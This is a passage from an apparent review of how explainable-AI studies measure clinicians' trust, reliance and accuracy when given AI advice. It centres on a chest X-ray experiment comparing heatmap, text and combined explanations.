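Most studies, whether their readers are people or simulated, record what readers decide, how long they take, how they answer a questionnaire, or some mixture of these. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another, so the claim that a combined explanation helps experts means something different for each measure.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

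Trust is an attitude, which *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) defines as a person's perceived confidence in a system's competence. Reliance is a behaviour, usually following the AI's advice. One dermatologist may doubt a mole classifier but follow it anyway because she has 30 patients waiting. Another may trust it but overrule it on a mole that hasn't changed in ten years.

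Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. More trust or reliance is therefore not an improvement in itself. An explanation that makes readers accept more of the AI's labels, whether correct or incorrect, increases reliance without making it more appropriate.

### Accuracy, over-reliance and under-reliance

Decision accuracy is the share of cases that readers get right, judged against a reference such as a biopsy result. It is close to what patients care about, but it can hide two opposite mistakes. Over-reliance, *O*, is the share of the AI's wrong labels that readers accept. Under-reliance, *U*, is the share of its right labels that they reject. If the AI is right in a share *q* of cases and there are only two possible answers, then

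$$\text{accuracy} = q(1-U)+(1-q)(1-O)$$

In a hypothetical example, an AI is right 70% of the time. Readers given one form of explanation accept 80% of its correct labels and 40% of its wrong ones. Readers given two forms accept 90% of the correct labels and 60% of the wrong ones.

| In 100 cases | One form | Two forms |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted, out of 70 | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 30 | 12 | 18 |
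| Accuracy | 74% | 75% |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 60% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 1.09 | 1.03 |

With the second form, readers accept seven more right labels but also six more wrong ones. Accuracy rises by one point while over-reliance grows by half, so a study that measured only accuracy would count this as a small success.

The last row measures how well readers tell right labels from wrong ones. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability to notice something from their general readiness to say yes:

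$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(1-U)-\Phi^{-1}(O)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.84 and 40% into −0.25, so readers with one form have a *d′* of 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09. Someone who accepts right and wrong labels equally often has a *d′* of zero, however many they accept. Readers with two forms have a *d′* of 1.03, so they tell right labels from wrong ones about as well as readers with one form, perhaps slightly less well. The main difference is that they accept labels more readily.

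With these acceptance rates, greater readiness to accept the AI's labels raises accuracy only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Even if the AI is right 70% of the time, when accepting a wrong label does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, this readiness raises the total harm over 100 cases from 38 units to 43.

Estimating *d′* requires plenty of wrong labels. If a reader sees only three and rejects them all, her over-reliance is zero and the formula gives infinity. Researchers then have to add a small correction or pool data from several readers.

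Accepting a label also doesn't prove that the AI influenced the reader, who may have reached the same answer alone. If researchers ask for an initial answer before showing the advice, they can count only the cases where the reader and the AI first disagreed. They can then report how often readers switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they keep a right answer when the AI is wrong.

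### Weight of advice

When the judgement is a number, such as a probability, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{initial estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate}-\text{initial estimate}}$$

If the dermatologist first puts the chance of melanoma at 30%, sees that the AI puts it at 80% and settles on 60%, the weight of advice is 30/50, or 0.6. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely.

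Weight of advice is more sensitive than a count of accepted labels because it registers shifts too small to change the diagnosis. But it does not distinguish good influence from bad. If a mole is harmless, an explanation that raises the weight of advice from 0.4 to 0.6 might move a doctor's final estimate of the chance of cancer from 50% to 60%, which is further from the truth. Studies that use this measure should therefore report it separately for good and bad advice.

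The weight is also unstable when the expert's first estimate is close to the AI's. If she begins at 78%, the AI says 80% and she ends at 84%, the weight is 3. If she begins at 80%, the weight is undefined. Researchers commonly limit values to between 0 and 1 or drop such cases, and they should choose the rule before seeing the data.

### Time and confidence

Time per case measures how long readers take when they have an explanation, but not why. A slow reader may be checking the rule carefully or may be confused by it, and a fast one may have found the answer quickly or skipped the explanation. Readers who take 30 seconds a case and score 74% get about 89 cases right in an hour, while those who take 40 seconds and score 75% get about 68 right. A screening service might prefer the faster readers and a melanoma clinic the more accurate ones.

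Confidence is how likely a reader thinks it is that her decision is right. Higher confidence is useful only if it matches accuracy. One check is overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Readers who are 82% confident on average and right 74% of the time are overconfident by 8 points. That average can conceal a reader who is equally sure of her good and bad decisions, so a second check, the Brier score, goes case by case:

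$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Here *c_i* is her confidence in decision *i*, from 0 to 1, and *y_i* is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A wrong decision made with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, and one made with 60% confidence adds 0.36.

### Perceived usefulness and satisfaction

People usually answer questionnaires by rating their agreement with a statement from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. One healthcare study measured perceived usefulness with the statement "The system helps me to make more informed decisions". To answer accurately, a clinician would need to know what she would have decided without the system, which she cannot observe. Her answer is still useful, because she may value an explanation that gives her something to tell the patient, and she may stop reading one she finds useless.

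The best-known satisfaction scale comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. The scale includes the statements "This explanation of how the [software] works has sufficient detail" and "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the [software]". The second statement concerns the ability that *d′* measures, which is telling right labels from wrong ones, but a respondent can sincerely agree with it and still lack that ability.

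Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers to judge whether each statement was relevant. Average agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across professional groups, and the recommended minimum is 0.50. The answers were consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. This statistic approaches 1 when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the rest, which can happen even if the statements all measure the wrong thing.

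The team then had eight students and junior researchers rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The gap was large but, with so few raters, fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. The test indicates that the scale can identify explanations that look poor, but it did not include a polished explanation that misdescribes the system.

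Asking people to rate several qualities of an explanation may not help much if they answer from one overall impression. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings of 30 counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change to get a different outcome. Explanations that scored high on satisfaction also tended to score high on trust, completeness and feasibility.

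Another questionnaire, the System Causability Scale, has ten statements adapted from a standard usability questionnaire and can be used in any field. Its only validation was a small pilot study in medicine, according to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024).

### Trust scales

The most common trust questionnaire in AI research is Jian, Bisantz and Drury's, published in 2000 for automation in general. It has 12 statements rated on a 7-point scale. Some express trust, such as "The system is reliable", and others express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". Researchers often reverse the scores on the distrust statements and average all 12 into one score.

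That practice assumes that distrust is the absence of trust. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025) tested this assumption in a preregistered online experiment in which 1,485 people watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems interact with users. Their answers fitted a model with trust and distrust as two dimensions better than a model with one. A doctor might consider a system accurate but still be wary of the company behind it, and a single average would put her in the middle with people who have no opinion. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) also examined the scale and a shorter form of it for use in organisations.

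This suggests that studies comparing explanation forms should report trust and distrust separately, since adding a rule to a heatmap could increase one without reducing the other. Even a perfectly valid trust scale measures an attitude, so its scores would not show whether someone accepts the AI's wrong labels.

### Experiments in which the measures disagree

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran two online experiments about the fat content of pictured meals. The participants were US workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, not nutritionists. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate, and was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either four pictures of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

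In the first experiment, 183 people saw the correct answer and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. This is a proxy task, a simpler substitute for the decision the AI is supposed to support. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 received AI advice with each type of explanation in turn, 19 received advice without explanations, and 18 had no AI.

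| Measure | Example pictures | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when predicting the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when making decisions (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Perceived helpfulness when making decisions (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.92 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

On the proxy task, people predicted the AI equally well with either explanation (64%) but trusted it more with the pictures. When they made real decisions, they trusted it more with the lists but were much worse at catching its mistakes. Over-reliance was 52% with the lists and 37% with the pictures. The averages imply a *d′*, which measures how well people told correct recommendations from wrong ones, of about 1.10 with pictures and 0.83 with lists. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, probably in part because each person saw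 only three wrong recommendations with each type.

When explanations were added to advice, the ratings and accuracy improved together. Trust and perceived helpfulness increased, and accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. But the ratings didn't show which of two kinds of explanation worked better, which is the kind of comparison a designer needs when deciding whether to add a rule to a heatmap. Ratings have also failed to predict how well people can anticipate a model's output, and in the X-ray study *Fool Me Once?*, clinicians over-relied on a form of explanation that they preferred.

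Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from how closely people attend to the explanations. People doing the proxy task must study an explanation to predict the AI, so they favour the kind that takes less effort. When people make their own decisions, they can skip the explanation and accept the advice, and they may assume that an AI with a demanding explanation is competent.

A third study by the same team fits this account. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the pictures. Thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations more closely. Experts who think aloud in an interview may likewise report preferences they wouldn't have during ordinary clinical work.

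Other experiments tested explanations with no content. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took the idea from a study in which people queuing at a photocopier were as willing to let someone cut in "because I have to make copies" as for a real reason. The team gave 30 people with an IT background a mock nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for their mother. Ten received no explanation, ten received a real one about calories and nutritional values, and ten received an empty one, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

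The median rating for trust in the algorithm and its recommendations was 3 in the group that got no explanation, 4 in the group that got an empty one and 5 in the group that got a real one. The medians for whether the app was trustworthy were 3, 4 and 4, in the same order. Four people in each of the two groups with explanations chose the salad the app recommended for lunch, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

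An empty sentence may therefore change behaviour as well as ratings, but the evidence is weak. With ten people per group, a gap as large as four to none would occur by chance about 9% of the time, and Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests. They recommend using an empty explanation as a baseline. A study of combined explanations could include a condition that pairs the heatmap with an empty sentence. If readers rate this pair as highly as the heatmap with a real rule, the rule's content is not raising their ratings.

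In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a larger test with 189 US residents, hardly any of whom called themselves experts. Participants learned to choose the best age to claim Social Security, the US state pension. Each practised on ten cases with either useful explanations, empty ones or none, then did ten more without help. People given useful explanations made smaller errors than those given empty ones (p = 0.0025), but their errors were not significantly smaller than those of people given none (p = 0.07). They also earned larger accuracy bonuses than both other groups.

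Participants nevertheless rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying, though with 63 people per group the study could easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation. The ratings didn't reflect a difference in quality that was clear from the test errors. However, the test measured what people had learned, not whether they could spot bad advice with an explanation in front of them.

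### Why a plausible explanation can score well

People who rate an explanation see the case, the label and the explanation, but not what the model computed. They can judge whether the explanation is clear and whether it agrees with what they know. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, call this agreement coherence and list it separately from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed.

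A dermatologist would probably rate a textbook rule about lesion borders above a heatmap centred on a ruler in the image, even if only the heatmap could reveal the classifier's problem. Her expertise helps her recognise a medically implausible reason, but not a plausible one that the classifier never used.

An explanation's plausibility can also affect how people judge the whole system. In an image classification experiment, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that participants underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. An explanation that faithfully describes a sound but unfamiliar method could therefore lower trust in a good model.

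Plausible explanations don't always persuade people. *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, calls explanations with high plausibility and low faithfulness "bogus explanations". It tested them on people guessing whether a Eurovision entry had won or lost, and participants tended to follow their own intuition. Most people have opinions about songs, and a radiologist with a firm view of an X-ray may be just as hard to persuade.

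### What healthcare studies record

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched five databases in May 2024 for healthcare studies in which people evaluated explanations from a working AI model. In 75 of the 82 studies, participants had formal medical knowledge, counting students and residents.

| Measure | Studies, out of 82 | Example of a question or record |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | "I understand what the system is thinking" |
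| Trust | about 30 | "Do you trust the AI assistance?" |
| Perceived usefulness | 25 | "The system helps me to make more informed decisions" |
| Decision performance | 23 | Diagnoses compared with a reference answer |
| Confidence | 22 | Self-rated confidence in a diagnosis |
| Speed | 12 | Seconds per case |
| Satisfaction | 11 | "Does it look good?" |
| Reliance | 2 | Willingness to test a patient less often |

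Only 17 of the 50 decision-support studies, about a third, measured performance and so checked whether decisions were right. Across all the studies, the review counts 23 that measured performance, which is generous because for at least two of them it quotes a measure of the model's accuracy rather than the users'. Four of the 12 studies of speed did not time participants and only asked them how fast the work felt.

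The count for reliance is low partly because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define reliance as willingness to hand control to the machine. They put studies that recorded whether users changed their decision after seeing the AI's output under "explanation power", along with three studies that used weight of advice. One study counted all four combinations of accepting and rejecting right and wrong output, but the review lists it under performance.

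Most teams wrote their own questions, and hardly any reused questions from earlier studies. The wording of the trust questions varied so much that an average of 4 out of 5 means something different in each study. One study asked whether participants could trust the system's information. Another asked whether explanations increase clinicians' trust in machine decisions, which invites an opinion about colleagues. A third used the statement "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results", which a doctor who ignores the interpretations but trusts the system because it has been accurate cannot answer properly.

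Researchers also disagree about which quality a question measures. The review lists "I feel very confident about using the system" as a measure of confidence, alongside questions about confidence in a diagnosis. It lists a question about which explanation best helped people understand the AI's assessment under both understanding and usefulness. Some overlap is unavoidable, but as a result two studies can both report an effect on usefulness even if they asked about different things.

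Twenty-five of the studies examined plausibility, which is whether the explanation contained what users expected, for instance by asking them how closely a heatmap matched their clinical judgement. Only one measured faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reflected the model's reasoning.

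## The chest X-ray experiment with heatmaps, text and both

*Fool Me Once?* comes closest to directly testing a combined explanation among the experiments that measured decisions as well as opinions. Maxime Kayser and nine colleagues asked 85 doctors and medical students to read chest X-rays with an AI's advice alone, with a heatmap added, with a written explanation added, and with both. The written explanations were free text, not rules, so the results apply to heatmaps combined with rules only by analogy.

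### The task

Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each condition. Every image came with a short note about the patient and one finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) or bleeding into the air sacs. Participants marked the finding as "Not present", "Maybe present" or "Definitely present". They also rated how useful the explanation was for deciding whether the AI was right.

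The team wanted people who could read chest X-rays but were not specialists, because decision support is generally thought to help them most. Of the 223 people who completed a screening form with three test X-rays, 85 took part, mainly from the UK and Romania. They ranged from medical students to radiologists in training. Each received a $38 voucher for the hour, and the top fifth of scorers received double.

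The supposedly different AIs in the four conditions were all the same image network. Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps from this network. The network's feature maps have 7 by 7 cells, a quarter as many as in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. A language model attached to the network generated the text. It was trained on sentences from real radiology reports that link a finding to its evidence. *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning* (Kayser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, gives this example: "Patchy left base opacity seen, which could be due to pneumonia and / or atelectasis."

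The language model received the network's label before it wrote anything, so it argued for the label even when the label was wrong.

The network was only moderately good, with an AUC of 0.75. Given one image with a finding and one without, it would score the one with the finding higher about three times in four. The team then chose 80 images so that the advice was right for 56 (70%) and wrong for 24. Each image appeared equally often in every condition.

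### How correct each explanation was

Before the experiment, three experienced radiologists examined 160 X-rays with the AI's advice and explanations. They judged whether the finding the AI suggested was present, and rated the heatmap, the text and the two together from 1 to 7 for correctness, meaning that the explanation contains true clinical information about the image. The team did not measure faithfulness, so a highly rated explanation could still misdescribe what the network had computed.

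A wrong label can come with a fairly correct explanation, because for wrong labels the team asked the radiologists how correctly the explanation showed findings that would be relevant to the label. Suppose the AI wrongly suggests pneumonia, and the heatmap marks a real hazy patch that has another cause. The radiologists could still rate the heatmap highly, because the patch would be relevant to pneumonia.

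The radiologists' majority vote served as the right answer, although they agreed only moderately, with kappa scores from 0.45 to 0.50 (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The team removed images that one radiologist had marked "Not present" and another "Definitely present", then selected 80 of the remaining images whose explanations covered the range of ratings as evenly as possible. Even with the removals, some of the 24 "wrong" labels may be defensible.

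The team then divided the explanations into a lower-rated half and a higher-rated half, which together with the correctness of the advice gives four kinds of case:

| | Explanation in the lower-rated half | Explanation in the higher-rated half |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice wrong** | Revealing: the AI wrongly suggests atelectasis, and the poor explanation helps people notice | Misleading: the AI wrongly suggests bleeding in the air sacs, and the good explanation wins people over |
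| **Advice right** | Confusing: the AI correctly suggests that the patient has inhaled material into the lungs, but the poor explanation puts people off | Convincing: the AI correctly suggests pneumonia, and the good explanation supports it |

Revealing and convincing cases are aligned, because the explanation matches the advice in quality. In misleading cases a good explanation accompanies bad advice, and in confusing cases a poor explanation accompanies good advice.

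### The statistical model

Wrong advice usually came with poorly rated explanations, so raw averages would have mixed up their effects. The team therefore used a mixed model with random effects for participants and images, and terms for whether the advice was right and which explanation the participant saw.

The model has three more sets of terms for interactions. The first lets the effect of each type of explanation differ between right and wrong advice. The second lets the effect depend on how correct the radiologists rated the explanation. The third lets a more correct explanation have opposite effects with right and wrong advice, since an accurate heatmap should help when the AI is right but may do harm when the AI is wrong. The model compares ratings only within each type of explanation. A 5 for a sentence isn't equivalent to a 5 for a heatmap, because a sentence makes more specific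 claims and can be right or wrong about more things.

Individual coefficients in such a model are hard to interpret. For example, the text coefficient applies only when the advice is wrong and the text has an average rating. The team therefore used the fitted model to predict accuracy in each condition and compared the predictions. The accuracy figures below are these predictions, not raw counts.

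Adding the 12 terms for explanations significantly improved the fit of a model that contained only the correctness of the advice and the two random effects (p = .005). The improvement was small, with the AIC, a score that penalises extra terms and is better when lower, falling from 5504.3 to 5500.1. Accuracy varied more between images than between participants (random-effect variances of 0.295 and 0.059). If average accuracy were 75%, it would be 64% for an image one standard deviation harder than average and 84% for one that much easier.

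The model accounts for differences in difficulty between images but, apart from the ratings, it assumes that an explanation helps equally on every image and for every participant. If the benefit does vary, the p-values are probably too small.

### Text made people agree more often

Across all 80 images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Each condition had about 1,700 decisions, so the experiment could reliably detect only overall differences of about 4 points or more.

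When the AI's advice was wrong, participants' accuracy was 7.3 percentage points lower with text alone than with text and heatmaps together, and 6.2 points lower than with heatmaps alone (both p < .05). In the misleading cases, where the advice was wrong but the explanation was fairly correct, participants who saw text were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than those who saw no explanation. That figure depends on very few images, because only 24 images had wrong advice and probably a minority of those were misleading cases.

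The same tendency to agree with the AI helped when its advice was right but its explanation was poor. In those cases, accuracy with text alone was 6.6 points higher than with heatmaps and 5.7 points higher than with both. Overall, people agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone, against an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Text seems mainly to have made people more willing to accept the AI's labels, whether right or wrong.

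How much this matters depends on the AI's accuracy. Losing 7.3 points on the 30% of cases with wrong advice lowers the overall result by 2.2 points, which a gain of 3.1 points on the other 70% would offset. Suppose text had that 3.1-point gain over the combination, and people behaved the same way whatever the AI's accuracy. Text alone would then beat the combination by about 2 points if the AI were right 90% of the time, but trail it by about 2 points if the AI were right half the time.

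Kayser's team suggests that people may trust text because it sounds assertive or human, but the experiment didn't vary either quality. Another possible reason is that text names the finding. Someone who reads "patchy opacity" may interpret an ambiguous shadow as an opacity. A heatmap only marks a place, so the reader still has to decide whether anything is there.

Physicians also seem to accept written advice more readily when it looks well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. Among physicians whose own answer was wrong, 34% adopted correct advice when it had no supporting citation and 77% when it had one. But when the physician had been right and the model was wrong, 92% resisted the advice without a citation and only 35% with one. The answers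 with citations may have been for different questions than those without, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

### Where the combination helped

In the aligned cases, where explanation and advice were both good or both poor, accuracy was highest with heatmaps and text combined. It was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation (p < .005), 7.1 points higher than with text alone (p < .005) and 4.5 points higher than with heatmaps alone (p < .05). The model's estimate for text alone was 76.5%, which implies 77.3% for no explanation, 79.1% for heatmaps alone and 83.6% for both.

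In these cases, text alone lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and heatmaps alone raised it by 1.8, so the two effects would add up to a gain of 1 point. Showing both raised accuracy by 6.3 points, which makes the interaction 5.3 points. The team did not report a test of this interaction, but people may have learned something from the pair that neither form provided alone. For example, a reader might compare a sentence about an opacity at the base of the left lung with a heatmap that highlights the shoulder, and conclude that the AI is mistaken. This explanation is a guess, because the team did not report how often the text and heatmap indicated different places.

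In the other cases, where the explanation and the advice did not match, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heatmaps (p < .05) and by 3.9 points with both (p = .06). The team found no comparable losses or gains with text alone. This fits the idea that people accepted the text fairly readily whether or not it was correct.

The paper also reports a 4.3-point gain for the combination in aligned cases but does not state the baseline, which must differ from the one used for the 6.3-point gain over no explanation. It may be accuracy with no explanation over all images, which would mean that people without explanations did 2 points worse on aligned images than on average. Or it may be the combination's own average. The 6.3-point figure is more useful because it compares the combination with no explanation on similar cases.

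Even that comparison is imperfect. Each type of explanation had its own ratings, so an image could count as aligned for the heatmap but not for the text. For the condition with no explanation, the team sorted the images by their average rating across the other three conditions. The aligned cases were partly different images in different conditions, and images varied a lot in difficulty. The model's adjustment for difficulty should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

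Because the team made many comparisons, an appendix applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to limit the share of false findings among the significant ones. It ranks the p-values and sets stricter thresholds for the smallest ones, so a result just below .05 stays significant only if most of the others are significant too. Some effects lost significance, but the combination's gain in aligned cases remained significant. The two main figures for over-reliance on text were reported only as p < .05, so they are less secure than the combination's gains over text and over no explanation in aligned cases, both p < .005.

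The result for aligned cases deserves more weight than a chance finding in a subset, because the team expected explanation correctness to matter before it collected the data. It preregistered the study and planned the sample size using the same statistical model, including the terms for correctness.

### Time and preference

| | No explanation | Heatmap | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in aligned cases | 77.3% | 79.1% | 76.5% | 83.6% |
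| Seconds per case | 36.0 | 39.6 | 42.8 | 43.1 |
| Average preference rank (1 is best) | 2.98 | 3.11 | 1.85 | 2.05 |
| Ranked first | 14.4% | 6.7% | 38.9% | 40.0% |
| Ranked last | 47.8% | 41.1% | 2.2% | 8.9% |

Participants spent 7.1 seconds (about 20%) longer on a case with both a heatmap and a text explanation than on one with no explanation. At those speeds, someone could read 100 X-rays an hour without explanations and about 84 with both. These averages exclude the 5.1% of cases that took more than two minutes, because the participant had probably been interrupted.

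Almost all the extra time came from the text. Participants took 3.5 seconds longer when text was added to a heatmap, but only 0.3 seconds longer (not a significant difference) when a heatmap was added to text. This fits Finzel's view that people take in a picture faster than a sentence. It could also mean that participants barely looked at the heatmap when they had text, but then it's hard to explain why they resisted wrong advice better with both.

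Participants spent about as long on incorrect explanations as on correct ones. If they took poor explanations as a sign that something was wrong, they reacted without noticeably slowing down.

In the survey after the experiment, participants gave text the best average rank, with the combination close behind. Slightly more people ranked the combination first, but more also ranked it third or last. Participants thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although their advice was equally accurate. Text also scored highest on all five survey questions about matters such as trust and transparency.

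People showed the same preference in their ratings during the task. They rated text the most useful explanation in every kind of case, including when they were wrong. They also rated explanations more useful when they agreed with the AI than when they disagreed, and this gap was larger for text and for the combination than for heatmaps (both p < .001). A high rating may therefore partly mean that the explanation supported what the person had already decided.

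Heatmaps were an exception when participants correctly rejected the AI's advice. In those cases, participants rated a heatmap as more useful the less correct it was. Apparently they noticed that it highlighted the wrong area and valued this as a clue that the advice was wrong. Ratings of text and of the combined explanations did not show this pattern. Participants seem to have been less aware of learning from incorrect text, or incorrect text may be harder to recognise.

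### Is the combination the most useful form?

Kayser's team concludes that combining heatmaps and text gives the most useful type of explanation, and Kayser repeats this in the thesis, but the results support a narrower claim.

The case for combining heatmaps and text is strongest when the alternative is text alone. Adding a heatmap reduced over-reliance, took almost no extra time and raised accuracy in aligned cases. Text alone did better when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. Adding a heatmap looks worthwhile for a system that already displays written explanations, unless the AI is so accurate that people should nearly always agree with it.

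The difference in accuracy between using both forms and using heatmaps alone was much smaller. When the advice was wrong, the two reported gaps imply that accuracy was only 1.1 points higher with both forms than with heatmaps alone. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, the difference was 0.9 points. The case for adding text to heatmaps therefore depends on the 4.5-point gain in aligned cases. People took 20% longer with both forms than with no explanation, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

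A reader also can't pick out the aligned cases beforehand. When an explanation looks good, the case could be convincing or misleading, depending on whether the advice is right. If she knew that a case was aligned, she could tell whether the advice was right without looking at the X-ray, because a good explanation would mean a right label and a poor one a wrong label. Nobody can therefore get the 6.3-point gain in practice by showing explanations only in aligned cases.

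A developer might be able to make aligned cases more common, however. The 80 images had 56 right labels and 24 wrong ones, and their explanations were split evenly between higher and lower ratings. If right and wrong labels were equally likely to have a higher-rated explanation, 40 images would be aligned. If every wrong label had a lower-rated explanation, 64 would be aligned. The team chose images to spread the ratings evenly, so the share of aligned cases in a hospital could be quite different.

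If the combination raised accuracy by 6.3 points in aligned cases and lowered it by 3.9 in the others, compared with no explanation, the overall gain would be 1.2 points with half the cases aligned and 4.3 points with 80% aligned. These estimates are rough because the baseline for the 3.9-point loss is also uncertain. But they suggest that explanations are more valuable if they get visibly worse when the AI is wrong than if they always look good. A language model that can write a persuasive sentence for any label would make misleading cases more common.

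Software might also flag suspicious explanations. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) measures how much of an explanation's weight falls inside the chest. It tests whether heatmaps for false alarms are less concentrated and whether this measure can improve error detection over the classifier's confidence score alone. A flag is useful only if it adds information to that score, since hospitals can display the score without any explanation.

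### Radiologists and rules

The participants had relevant medical training but weren't experts at the task, and radiologists could benefit more or less than they did from combined explanations. A radiologist can more easily notice when a heatmap highlights harmless tissue or a sentence describes an opacity that isn't there, so she might benefit more. But she might also see at once whether the patient has pneumonia and not need an explanation.

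Some evidence suggests that experience protects against persuasive text. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with different kinds of explanation, some from a language model. Lay people followed the AI more uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. DHInsights, reporting on what seem to be the same experiments, writes that explanations often made participants more confident whether or not the AI was right, even when the explanations were deliberately poor. The 7.3-point gap might therefore be smaller among radiologists, but Kayser's team did not test any.

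Replacing the text with rules could also change the result. A radiologist can check a sentence such as "patchy left base opacity seen" against the X-ray because it describes the patient. An anchor is a rule that describes the classifier, so she can't use the X-ray to check whether its precision is 0.97. She can judge only whether its conditions apply to this patient and make medical sense.

A rule might cause less over-reliance than a text explanation because it sounds less like a colleague, or it might cause more if people mistake its precision for the chance that the diagnosis is right. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

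### Later studies

No team seems to have repeated the experiment with new participants. The chapter in Kayser's thesis covers the same 85 people, so it is not independent evidence. Two studies from 2026 also combined images with text, but measured other outcomes.

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians about visual, written and combined explanations. The physicians rated a report with a box drawn around the relevant area highest. Across all explanation types, half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses. The preference for a box suggests that the design of the visual part matters, and that heatmaps may not have been the best visual to pair with text in the X-ray experiment. But the ratings don't measure whether physicians would catch more errors with a box.

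*Co-Annotator* (2026) tested visual guidance and drafted text, separately and together, with four trainee eye doctors documenting a retinal disease. The combination gave better results than either alone, and the drafts cut the time spent editing comments by 67%. The doctors wanted the heatmaps reduced to two or three main points, and three of the four found it most helpful to click on a piece of text and see its source in the image. Such links would make it easier to check each claim, which people in the X-ray experiment had to do by eye. But all the doctors used the versions in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

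## Other experiments in which professionals decide with AI help

The chest X-ray experiment did not include experts in the task or test rule-based explanations. Other experiments have tested professionals on decisions from their own fields, such as dermatologists judging moles, psychiatrists choosing antidepressants and neurosurgeons reading brain scans. None of them tested both a combination of explanation forms and each of those forms alone, so they provide limited evidence about combining forms.

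### Adding a clinical explanation to an attribution plot

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience of prescribing blood products before operations. For each written case, they made a decision, saw an AI's advice and decided again. The advice gave either the AI's result alone, the result with a SHAP plot, or the result with both the plot and a clinical explanation. A SHAP plot is a feature attribution that scores how far each input, such as a blood count, pushed the prediction up or down. Participants saw six cases with each version of the advice, and the researchers balanced the order.

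The outcome was acceptance, measured as weight of advice.

| Average weight of advice | Result only | Result and SHAP plot | Result, plot and clinical explanation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.135 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.004 |

The senior doctors followed the result least when it came without reasons and changed most when they got reasons. This seems to conflict with the idea that experience makes doctors harder to persuade, although they may have been right to change. The weight rose only from 0.48 to 0.58 (p = 0.67) in surgical departments, but from 0.43 to 0.83 in emergency departments. With 63 people spread over several departments, such differences could easily be due to chance.

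These numbers don't show that patients would have received better treatment. If the AI was often wrong, the fullest version may have done the most harm.

The experiment also has no version with the clinical explanation alone. The residents' figure rose by 0.08 when the plot was added and by another 0.14 when the clinical explanation was added, but it might have reached 0.73 with the clinical explanation and no plot. The fullest version combines two forms of explanation only if the clinical explanation adds medical reasons that the SHAP scores don't contain, rather than repeating the same attribution in medical language.

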